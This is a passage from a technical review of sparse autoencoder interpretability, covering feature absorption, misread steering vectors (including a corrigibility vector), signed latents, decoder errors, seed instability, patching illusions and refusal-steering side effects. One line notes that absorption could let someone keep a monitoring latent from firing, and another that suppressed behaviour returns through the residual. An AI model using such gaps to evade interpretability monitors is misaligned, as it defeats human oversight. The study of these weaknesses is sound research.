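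Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any particular encoder. In an optimal dictionary, if one latent fires only when another is active, the two must have the same direction. So "labrador" can't have its own latent alongside a "dog" latent that fires on every dog. One solution is for the "dog" latent not to fire on labradors. An SAE for GPT-2 showed no violations of this rule among 3,700 frequently active latents on the kind of text used to train it, but violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. So the cases a latent misses depend on the training text, and which latents fire together can change on other text.

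Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active latents. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only counts cases where the general latents are completely inactive and one specific latent has a much larger effect than any other. However, they set the cutoffs by inspecting examples, and nearly all the evidence from language models concerns spelling. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

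Absorption on a given word should recur whenever the word appears in a similar context, so researchers can find it with labelled examples more easily than they can find a flip that requires a search. For the same reason, someone who wants to keep a monitoring latent from activating could look for words whose own latents have absorbed the feature.

### Reading a steering vector with the encoder

Many steering vectors don't come from an SAE. People sometimes run such a vector through an SAE's encoder to learn which features it adds, but the result can be meaningless even when the vector steers the model as intended. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it.

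They used multiple-choice questions and paired each one with two answers, one corrigible and one not. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations at the two answers. Adding it to Gemma 2 2B shifted the model's preference between the answers, most strongly at layer 14. They then ran this vector, vectors for six other behaviours, and a vector of zeros through the encoder of an SAE for that layer. The same two latents came out on top every time. These are their readings for four of the eight vectors:

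| Vector | Latent 4888 | Latent 15603 |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 89.06 | 35.94 |
| Corrigibility | 95.04 | 36.34 |
| Sycophancy | 90.90 | 36.69 |
| Refusal | 101.77 | 41.35 |

The encoder was mostly reporting its own constants. Write $v = h_+ - h_-$ for the difference between two activations, and $b_i$ for latent $i$'s constant. The difference between the two raw scores is

$$(e_i \cdot h_+ + b_i) - (e_i \cdot h_- + b_i) = e_i \cdot v$$

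so the constant cancels. Running $v$ itself through the encoder gives $e_i \cdot v + b_i$, with the constant left over. For latent 4888 this constant is about 86. It normally offsets a large negative contribution that is present in almost every activation, but the subtraction has removed that contribution from $v$. Making $v$ longer doesn't bring it back.

The other obstacle is that a steering vector adds some features and suppresses others, but the encoder can't output negative values. Of the latents that fired on either set of answers, 51.2% fired more strongly on the non-corrigible answers. For the other six behaviours, about half of the 100 largest differences in activation were also negative.

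When a steering vector suppresses one feature, the encoder's output can make it look as if the vector adds a different one. Latent 14004 fires on the uncorrigible answers, and the steering vector pushes against it. Latent 3517 rarely fires on either set of answers, but it points in nearly the opposite direction to 14004, with a cosine of −0.82. When the encoder was applied to the steering vector, 14004 had an activation of zero and 3517 was active. Someone interpreting the vector from these activations would say it adds whatever 3517 represents.

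This undermines claims about what a steering vector represents when they rest on an encoder's reading of it. It doesn't cast doubt on the vector's effect on the model, which Mayne and colleagues measured without the SAE. It also doesn't show that the encoder misreads ordinary activations, because the differences between activations are unlike anything in its training data. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately and subtracting the readings. This allows negative amounts and gives the encoder only inputs like those it was trained on, but an encoder error in either set would end up in the result. They left testing this method to future work.

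### Latents that can read both signs

If the problem is that readings can't be negative, an obvious fix is to allow negative readings. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives each latent two thresholds. The reading is positive when the latent's score is above the upper threshold, negative when it is below the lower one, and zero in between. Both signs use the same decoder direction.

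In Bal's example, latent 78 could then be positive for feature 1 and negative for feature 8, and ablating it would remove whichever feature was present. If both were present at equal strength, they would cancel in the activation vector, so no encoder could recover them.

Wieciech and colleagues tested the design on two small language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. It rebuilt the activations about as well as a comparable SAE with non-negative readings and twice as many latents (the shares of variance explained were within 2.5 percentage points), and far fewer of its latents were dead. They report that in intervention tests, a single signed latent could push the model's behaviour in both directions, whereas a pair of ordinary latents with opposite directions did not. A related design called AbsTopK keeps the $k$ scores furthest from zero, whatever their sign. According to Dorrell, the opposite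 pairs that Sun and colleagues found disappear under AbsTopK.

The two sides of a signed latent are usually not opposites in meaning. Wieciech and colleagues had the texts on each side compared in a blinded audit, and oppositions that could be named were rare in both their design and the alternative designs. One latent had Parent Revolution, an American education group, on one side and media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. A signed latent therefore often needs two unrelated names, and an experimenter who steers it down to suppress one concept may add the other.

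Signed readings also allow a new kind of error, in which the encoder gets the sign wrong. If it reads −1 for a feature that is present at strength 1, ablation subtracts −1 and so doubles the feature instead of removing it. Their encoder also scores each activation with the latent's own decoder direction, so it can't tilt away from overlapping features, as the vector (1, −0.75) did in the earlier example. Nobody seems to have tested whether one-token edits flip signed latents more or less easily than ordinary ones.

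Absorption needs a different fix. Wieciech and colleagues say their method doesn't target it, and negative readings wouldn't remove the incentive for it, since leaving the "starts with S" latent off would still make the code for "short" sparser.

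## When the decoder direction itself is wrong

In the absorption example, the latent for "short" had a decoder direction that was half "short" and half "starts with S". Steering with that direction adds both features on every text, and a better encoder would not change this. A wrong direction spoils every intervention on every text, including steering by a fixed amount, while a flip spoils only the interventions that use the reading, and only on the texts where it happens.

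### A direction that is nearly right

Suppose a model uses the direction $w$ for refusal and the direction $u$ for apology. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. An SAE has a latent named "refusal" with the decoder direction

$$d = 0.90\,w + 0.44\,u$$

Its cosine similarity with $w$ is 0.90, just enough for Bal to count a feature as recovered. (The 0.44 is $\sqrt{1 - 0.90^2}$, because $d$ also has length 1.) Now take an activation with one unit of refusal and no apology:

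| Intervention | Refusal | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Steering by 1 | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| Latent ablation, with a reading of 1 | 0.10 | −0.44 |
| Projection removal | 0.19 | −0.39 |

Steering along $d$ adds 0.44 units of apology for every 0.90 units of refusal. Projection removal subtracts $0.90\,d$, the activation's component along $d$. This leaves 19% of the refusal and pushes apology from 0 to −0.39.

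Suppose the experimenter measures the log-probability that the next word is "Sorry", and it rises by 0.5 per unit of refusal and by 3 per unit of apology. Steering by 1 then raises it by $0.45 + 1.32 = 1.77$. The effect claim holds, because the vector does cause this increase and repeating the experiment will reproduce it. But the identity claim fails, because three-quarters of the increase comes from apology. A use claim is also doubtful, because the ablation could change the output through the −0.44 of apology even if the model made no use of refusal.

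A robust encoder wouldn't help, since the table is already based on a correct reading of refusal. The usual control with a random direction wouldn't expose the problem either. In 2,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with $u$, so it adds almost no apology.

A unit-length decoder direction that has a cosine of 0.90 with the correct direction also has a stray component of about 0.44, and the damage depends on which features that component affects. If it were spread evenly over 100 features at right angles to one another, each would get only 0.044, and perhaps none of them would matter. The cosine would still be 0.90 if the whole 0.44 fell on a single feature.

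### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

When an SAE fails to report a feature, O'Neill and colleagues' slower search, which keeps the dictionary but not the encoder, can help to show which half is at fault. For each activation, a solver looks for the readings that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h - b_{dec} - W_{dec}\,z\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the readings, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. This is sparse coding. A common algorithm for it is FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which works roughly like this:

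1. Set every reading to zero.
2. Subtract the current reconstruction from $h$, score what is left against every decoder direction, and add a small multiple of each score to the matching reading.
3. Move every reading a fixed distance towards zero, stopping at zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times or more, starting each round slightly further along in the direction of the last change, which speeds things up.

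In the three-colour example with red and green both at strength 1, the one-pass encoder reads 0.5 for each. Suppose the solver allows only non-negative readings, $\lambda$ is close to zero, and the solver uses a suitable step size and no speed-up. Its readings for red and green then rise from 0.33 to 0.56 to 0.70 and on towards 1, while blue stays at 0. They approach the correct values because each round scores only the part of the activation that the current readings don't account for. The solver has its own bias, because the penalty shrinks the readings. With $\lambda = 0.1$, red and green would both stop at 0.8.

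If the solver recovers features that the encoder missed, the dictionary's directions were good enough and the encoder caused the failure. If it doesn't, the dictionary may be wrong, or the activation may not contain enough information for any method to recover the features. Running the solver with the true dictionary distinguishes these two cases, but the true dictionary is known only for artificial data whose features the experimenter chose.

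A solver also gives wrong readings when the dictionary is wrong. Suppose the activation contains one unit of apology and no refusal, and no other direction in the dictionary can account for the apology. The best available code then gives the "refusal" latent a reading of about 0.44. So using a solver to check whether a flipped latent's feature is still there, as suggested earlier, works only if the latent's direction is right.

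### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between an encoder's readings and the best sparse code for the same activation. The encoder "amortises" the search for this code because training it once replaces a new optimisation for every input. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer encoder can't always close this gap, using an argument similar to the three-colour example.

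Suppose there are $N$ features, the activation vector has $M$ entries with $M < N$, and any two features can occur together. Leave out the constants, and suppose the encoder always reads every feature exactly:

- When feature $i$ is present alone at strength 1, latent $i$ must have a raw score of 1.
- When features $i$ and $j$ are both present, their contributions to each raw score add up, and latent $i$ must still score 1. Feature $j$ must therefore contribute exactly zero to latent $i$.
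- The same holds for every pair, so the $N$ raw scores would have to vary independently of one another.

But the encoder computes all $N$ scores from only $M$ numbers, so they can't.

The theorem covers the case where a solver could have succeeded, and it requires exact readings for every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result and doesn't contradict earlier proofs that simple encoders do well on most inputs under suitable conditions. It doesn't show how many inputs are misread or by how much. The three-colour encoder switches on the right latents for each colour alone and for every pair, and gets only the values wrong. That is good enough for a claim about detection, but ablating red using those readings would leave half of it in place.

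To measure the gap, they made artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true feature with one latent, correlates their strengths across many inputs, and averages the correlations. A perfect score is 1. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary encoder, and the solver scored highest.

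The solver's advantage over the SAE's encoder mostly disappeared when both used a dictionary the SAE had learned itself. A method that used sparse coding throughout, and so learned a different dictionary, scored over 10% higher than both.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained all three kinds of model on GPT-2, where nobody knows the true features. They had GPT-4o describe 500 latents from each model and predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. The median score was about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and sparse coding, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. Each model had learned its own dictionary, so the higher score could come from better directions as well as better readings. They also say they hadn't tuned the sparse coding properly.

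### Combinations the SAE has never seen

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) asked directly whether the encoder or the decoder is to blame when SAEs fail. They also used artificial data, but tested the SAEs on combinations of features that had never occurred in training.

In one version with 100 features, 10 are active at a time. In training, whenever feature 1 is active, the other nine come from features 2 to 50. Inputs without feature 1 can contain any of the rest. In the test, feature 1 always appears with nine features from 51 to 100. Every feature thus appears in training, but feature 1 never appears there with any of features 51 to 100. An encoder can learn to treat features 2 to 50 as evidence for feature 1, but a solver with a fixed dictionary cannot.

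They computed the readings in several ways:

| How the readings were found | Dictionary | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | The SAE's | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Solver starting from zero | The SAE's | about the same |
| Solver starting from the encoder's readings | The SAE's | about the same |
| Solver | Learned by alternating between solving for readings and updating directions | about 0.75–0.95 |
| Solver | The true one | at least 0.83 on new combinations |

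The last row shows that the activations contained enough information. The solver did badly with the SAE's dictionary because the directions were wrong. Rescaling them made no difference, so their lengths weren't the problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main limit.

The main comparison used one value of $\lambda$ for the solver, but the appendix includes a test with 5,000 features and a better value. In that test, replacing the encoder with the solver raised the MCC from about 0.25 to about 0.4 for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. With the true dictionary, the MCC was about 0.95. Replacing the encoder therefore closed about a fifth of the gap, and closing the rest required better decoder directions.

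TopK SAEs with 100 features seem to be an exception. Their decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and the solver reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations using that dictionary. But only about half of the latents that the encoder activated were correct, and in another experiment with 100 features the encoder's MCC levelled off at 0.35–0.45 even on familiar combinations. In this setting, the encoder seems to be weaker than the decoder. The paper is inconsistent about whether TopK's directions stay good as the number of features grows. According to the text, the good directions are gone by 5,000 features, but according to a figure caption, the cosine is above 0.9 at every size.

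The larger tests were also short of data. With 5,000 features, 10 active at a time and 5,000 training examples, each feature occurs in only about ten examples. The alternating method failed there too, with an average cosine of about 0.25. With 100 features, it needed 1,000 examples to reach an MCC of 0.98, while the SAEs hardly improved even with 100,000. A lack of data could therefore explain much of the poor performance with 5,000 features, but not the SAEs' failure with 100. SAEs for language models usually train on millions or billions of tokens.

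Barin-Pacela and colleagues then turned to Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained classifiers on eight text datasets, using either the raw activations, an SAE's readings, or the readings from a solver with a dictionary learned by the alternating method. These are the average accuracies:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE readings | 92.21% | 94.63% |
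| Solver with its own dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, the solver beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. This shows that sparse coding is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, but we can't tell whether the SAE's dictionary was the problem, because the winning method changed both the dictionary and the way of finding readings. The test texts were also the same kind as the training texts. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary language, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues couldn't repeat their main test on a real model.

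The two sets of artificial experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. A solver does better than the encoder when the dictionary is correct, but usually not much better when an SAE has learned the dictionary, because the solver can only combine the directions it is given. If this carries over to language models, an encoder that resists one-token attacks would fix the smaller of the two problems. Ablations would subtract a more accurate amount of the decoder direction, but the direction would still be wrong.

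### When the data settle the dictionary

Nobody can compare a language model's dictionary with the true one, but we can ask whether more than one dictionary fits the activations. If so, whether a dictionary includes a particular direction depends partly on chance during training.

Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation can have more than one sparse code. If we add a "yellow" direction to the three colours, midway between red and green, then one unit of red plus one unit of green gives exactly the same vector as one unit of yellow. An encoder can output either code and reconstruct the activation perfectly. Ablating the red latent removes a full unit of red if the encoder outputs red and green, but does nothing if it outputs yellow. We can't tell from the activation vector which encoder is right.

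Two codes with at most $k$ active latents each can give the same vector only if some combination of at most $2k$ directions adds up to zero. Red plus green minus yellow is such a combination. The standard way to rule this out is the restricted isometry property, which requires that for some $\delta$ below 1,

$$(1 - \delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert W_{dec}\,z\rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2$$

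for every $z$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. In other words, any small group of directions behaves almost as if they were at right angles. There are far too many groups to check. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore require it only for combinations that arise from the data.

They prove that two separately trained SAEs must end up with nearly the same directions and readings, apart from their order and signs, under these conditions:

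- Both SAEs reconstruct the activations almost perfectly.
- Their dictionaries satisfy the restricted isometry property on the combinations that occur.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, and no two of them always occur together.
- The strengths within each combination vary enough.

The third condition is the easiest to doubt in a language model. Suppose a chatbot apologised every time it refused, with the refusal and apology features always equally strong. The activations would then contain only the sum of the two features, and a single direction halfway between them would explain the data perfectly. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the refusal direction, and training on more text from the same chatbot wouldn't bring it closer.

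The theorem guarantees that training runs agree, but they could all be wrong. Nelson and colleagues call this agreement a "bare minimum" for some uses. They also prove that runs can agree on the dictionary and still disagree on the readings, for the reason the yellow example illustrates.

They then measured both kinds of agreement on Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 4,096 directions and 40 active latents. After pairing up the latents of two SAEs, they averaged the cosines between paired directions. For the readings, they took all the latents that were active in either SAE and computed the share that were active in both. They did this once with the SAEs' own encoders and once with a solver on the same dictionaries:

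| SAE | Reconstruction error | Cosine of paired directions | Shared active latents, encoder | Shared active latents, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 39.8% | 35.0% |
| With signed readings | 0.177 | 0.873 | 63.1% | 39.8% |
| Also trained towards the isometry property | 0.179 | 0.858 | 52.6% | 47.2% |
| Also with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 37.5% | 34.3% |

For the ordinary TopK SAE, the solver made the active latents agree slightly less, so the one-pass encoder isn't the main source of the disagreement. The five-step encoder, which works a little like FISTA, gave the best reconstruction but the least agreement. When the same design was trained on simple artificial data, its latents agreed almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.999. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on real activations gets stuck in different solutions.

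Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the decoder directions are right. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason. With a fixed number of active latents, the dictionary that reconstructs best can have directions that each mix several concepts.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched latents between the two SAEs and counted a latent as shared if its encoder vector and its decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Only 42% of latents were shared in an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, and 30% in one with about 131,000 latents for Llama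 3 8B.

Training more SAEs with different seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Overlap between seeds rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents. It was also lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap between ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

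At least one of the latents without a counterpart was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well (0.865 out of 1). But its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. An accurate description of a latent therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the same one.

A threshold of 0.7 is also lenient for steering. Two directions with a cosine of exactly 0.7 count as the same latent, but adding one unit of the first adds 0.7 units along the second and 0.71 units at right angles to it. Most shared pairs were probably much closer than this, because the similarities fell into a high group and a low group with relatively few in between.

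In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and got a more reassuring result. On average, a decoder direction from one SAE reappeared in another about 75% of the time, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. Many directions reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The higher figure doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, who used larger dictionaries and other models, and required the encoder vectors to match as well.

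The unstable latents also contributed less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the stable latents still did much more harm to both. An experimenter who picks a latent with a large effect is therefore more likely to have a stable one, at least in this model. The experiment removed many latents at once, though, so it provides little evidence about how strongly a single unstable direction can steer.

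Although the unstable directions differed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. Each run seems to divide the same region differently. Suppose two features occupy a plane, one run learns directions along the two axes, and another learns directions rotated by 30 degrees. Removing the whole plane has the same effect with either dictionary, but steering with one latent has a different effect in each. In GPT-2, the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so removing everything they cover would probably break the model. Someone would first have to find smaller groups of directions that reappear together across runs.

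Training a second SAE with a different random seed gives a check on the direction. If the "refusal" latent has no close counterpart in the new dictionary, its direction may be one of several ways to divide up the same region, and the name deserves less trust. The measured effect of steering with that direction doesn't depend on this check. A close counterpart is weaker evidence for the name than a missing one is against it, because both SAEs learn from the same activations. If the model always apologises when it refuses, both will probably learn the same mixture of refusal and apology.

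## What a successful intervention leaves unproved

Steering a model into refusing shows only that later layers respond to the "refusal" direction, not how the model refuses on its own. This is true even if the encoder makes no errors and the direction matches exactly one feature. Showing that the model uses the direction on a given input also requires evidence that its activations had a component along that direction before steering, which steering doesn't test.

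Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which the two come apart. It copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden entries:

$$x \;\to\; h = (x,\,0,\,x) \;\to\; y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first entry varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third carries the signal from input to output.

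With an input of 1, adding 2 to the second entry changes the output from 1 to 5, the same output that an input of 5 would give. The effect claim about the second entry is true, but the use claim is false because the network never uses that entry. Ablating the entry would reveal this, since there is nothing to remove.

### A patch that wakes an idle pathway

Patching looks safer than steering because it only copies values that the model produced on another input. But Makelov and colleagues show that it can also work through a dormant entry, if the patch runs along a mixture of directions. Take $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which is half disconnected and half dormant, and patch along it from input 5 into input 1:

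1. The component of $h$ along $v$ is about 0.71 on input 1 and 3.54 on input 5.
2. The patch adds the difference, 2.83, times $v$, which is (2, 2, 0).
3. The hidden entries go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The difference between the two inputs comes entirely from the first entry, but the patch affects the output only through the second. Patching the third entry also gives 5, so we can't tell from the output which patch followed the network's normal route.

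They found something similar in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John, mentions John again as the giver of a gift, and stops just before the recipient's name, the model fills in "Mary". Earlier work had traced this to attention heads that pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and had found no significant contribution from the layer-8 MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately).

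Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They found one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after the same layer. Then they patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared:

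| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part that the relevant heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

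Copying all of the MLP's hidden activations slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but copying them along only one direction removed nearly half of it. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they can't affect the MLP's output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

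### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion.

They first criticize the test in the second row of the table, which deletes the part of a direction that the output ignores and patches along the rest. In the tiny network, both sides regard the third entry as a sound direction, but patching along it after this deletion has only 20% of the original effect.

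That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch keeps its full effect, contrary to a footnote in the reply. But then a patch along the mixed direction $v$ also passes the test, because the network has only one output and the usable part of every direction lies along the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

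They also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since DAS flips about 85% in some of their own work. But a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this job in GPT-2, and three components with an effect of this size would together flip the answer.

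The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may simply make the model give one particular answer.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a component. Both papers accept that rotating the coordinates of the tiny network's hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. Wu, Geiger and colleagues conclude that these effects are simply facts about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real model, the rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components, which seem to do different jobs.

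For a claim that the model uses a feature, the third row of the table matters more than the name. When the names in the prompt swap places, the MLP's actual response doesn't push the model towards the wrong answer. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two signals that cancel out. Even then, patching only one of them would create a combination that the model doesn't normally produce.

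### How far this applies to decoder directions

The pure form of the illusion is unlikely in an SAE, because an SAE trains its decoder directions to reconstruct activations, whereas DAS trains a direction for its effect on the output. If activations vary only along a disconnected direction, a decoder direction halfway between it and a dormant one can reconstruct at most half of the variance. Training would therefore pull the decoder direction away from the dormant one.

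It also helps that SAEs are often applied to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that leaves all later components unaffected. An SAE on an MLP's hidden activations doesn't have this protection.

Choosing latents by their effect on the output brings back some of the pressure that DAS applies. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, work out what this pressure does. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations on two inputs, and $w$ the slope of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by

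$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Copying the whole vector changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$. If we split the space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to this total. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the others together move the output the opposite way. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole vector has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.21, and the one perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21.

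On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the training objective causes most of this kind of gap, which largely disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole vector instead of maximising the right answer. A larger effect alone is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the concept.

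Anyone who patches a latent could also copy the whole activation vector between the same two inputs and compare the effects. In GPT-2's MLP, the difference between −8% and 46.7% would have been a clear warning. But this comparison would not reveal the problem in the tiny network, where patching along $v$ and copying the whole vector both raise the output by 4.

Latent patching has a further weakness, because the encoder and the decoder supply different parts of the effect. If the latent is on for both inputs, its reading changes by $e \cdot \Delta$, and the effect is approximately

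$$(w \cdot d)(e \cdot \Delta)$$

A dictionary error could also produce a convincing patch if the encoder responds to something that doesn't affect the later layers, but the decoder writes something that does. This can't happen if the encoder and decoder match the same feature.

Steering has none of these protections, because it doesn't depend on any difference between inputs. Even steering with a perfect decoder direction can activate a pathway that is otherwise inactive on the given text.

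The reply's advice also applies here. Researchers should test a latent on prompts they didn't use to choose it, and report both how often the answer changes and how far the probabilities move.

### Side effects

An effect claim can also be true while leaving out most of what the intervention did. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 latents in each of four models, adding one unit of the decoder direction at the last token. The study measured two things:

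- Stability is how closely the change in the model's next-token scores in each context resembles the average change. It uses the absolute cosine, so 1 means that all the changes lie along one line.
- Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer's SAE whose readings move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the next-token scores.

Duan then tried to predict both stability and the number of later latents disturbed, using information available before steering, such as how close a latent's decoder direction is to its neighbours and how strongly it would affect the output if fed there directly. The rank correlations were 0.40–0.59 for a version of stability that counts reversals against a latent, and 0.38–0.63 for the number disturbed.

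For a more practical test, Duan ranked latents that the predictor hadn't seen and steered with the best and worst of them in new contexts. There were 25–32 latents in each group:

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
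| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved significantly on both stability and collateral, and its collateral result was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Pythia improved significantly only on stability, and Gemma and Llama only on collateral. The best single predictor also varied from model to model, so nobody can yet give a general rule for picking a clean latent.

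The low stability in the two larger models matters more for claims about a direction's effect than the modest gains from screening do. A stability of about 0.2 means that the change in a given context has little in common with the average change. A claim such as "this direction makes the model more formal" might therefore describe the average change but not the change in most individual texts.

But the intervention was weak compared with Jørgensen and Hansen's, and stronger ones might have more consistent effects. The measure of collateral effects also relies on another SAE's encoder, so it may count latents near their cutoff that switched on or off after a trivial change.

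Side effects also appear in behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified latents that mediate refusal. The model resisted single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks better, but its performance fell across several benchmarks, even on safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal.

They suggest that refusal features may be more entangled with general abilities than people had thought. It may also be that any steering of that strength harms the model, as steering with He and colleagues' random latent seemed to do. Steering equally hard along unrelated directions would help to distinguish these explanations. If performance falls just as much, the loss is weak evidence about refusal features in particular.

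### One route or the only route

Suppose that ablating the "refusal" latent makes a model comply with a request it had refused. If the encoder's reading was right and equal-sized edits along other directions do nothing, the latent contributed to the refusal. This doesn't show that the model always needs the latent to refuse.

For example, suppose a model refuses when the total push towards refusal is at least 2.5. On one request, the latent supplies 2 units and the residual supplies 1. Ablating the latent leaves 1, so the model complies. On another request, the residual supplies 3 units, and the model refuses even with the latent at zero. The first experiment correctly identified the latent as a cause of that refusal, but the model can also refuse without it.

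Leaving out the residual badly disrupted both Marks and colleagues' language model and one of Jin and colleagues' robot-control models, so it isn't just harmless noise. As Duan notes, Engels and colleagues (2024) could predict a substantial part of the residual from the original activation, which suggests that the residual has structure.

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) report in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a suppressed behaviour can return while the chosen latents stay suppressed, and they trace its return mainly to the residual. This is a problem for safety measures that rely on suppressing a latent, because they need that latent to be the only route to the behaviour. The claim that a model uses a latent on one input is much weaker, since it can be true even if there are other routes.

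Adding latents or naming them better wouldn't necessarily solve this if the intervention keeps the whole residual. Holding the latent at zero across a wide range of prompts can reveal other routes, but it can't prove that none exist.

### When no effect means nothing

If ablating a latent changes nothing, the model may not have used it. The result could also come from the false zeros or duplicate information described earlier, from an output measure too coarse to detect the effect, or from other components compensating. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which normally inactive parts of a model took over when researchers ablated a component.

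A positive control is a case where the method should produce an effect. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) show why positive controls matter in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, although they used probes and whole activation vectors instead of SAE latents. They trained a probe to read candidate answers from Qwen3.5-4B as it reasoned through puzzles, then steered the model along the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a different candidate.

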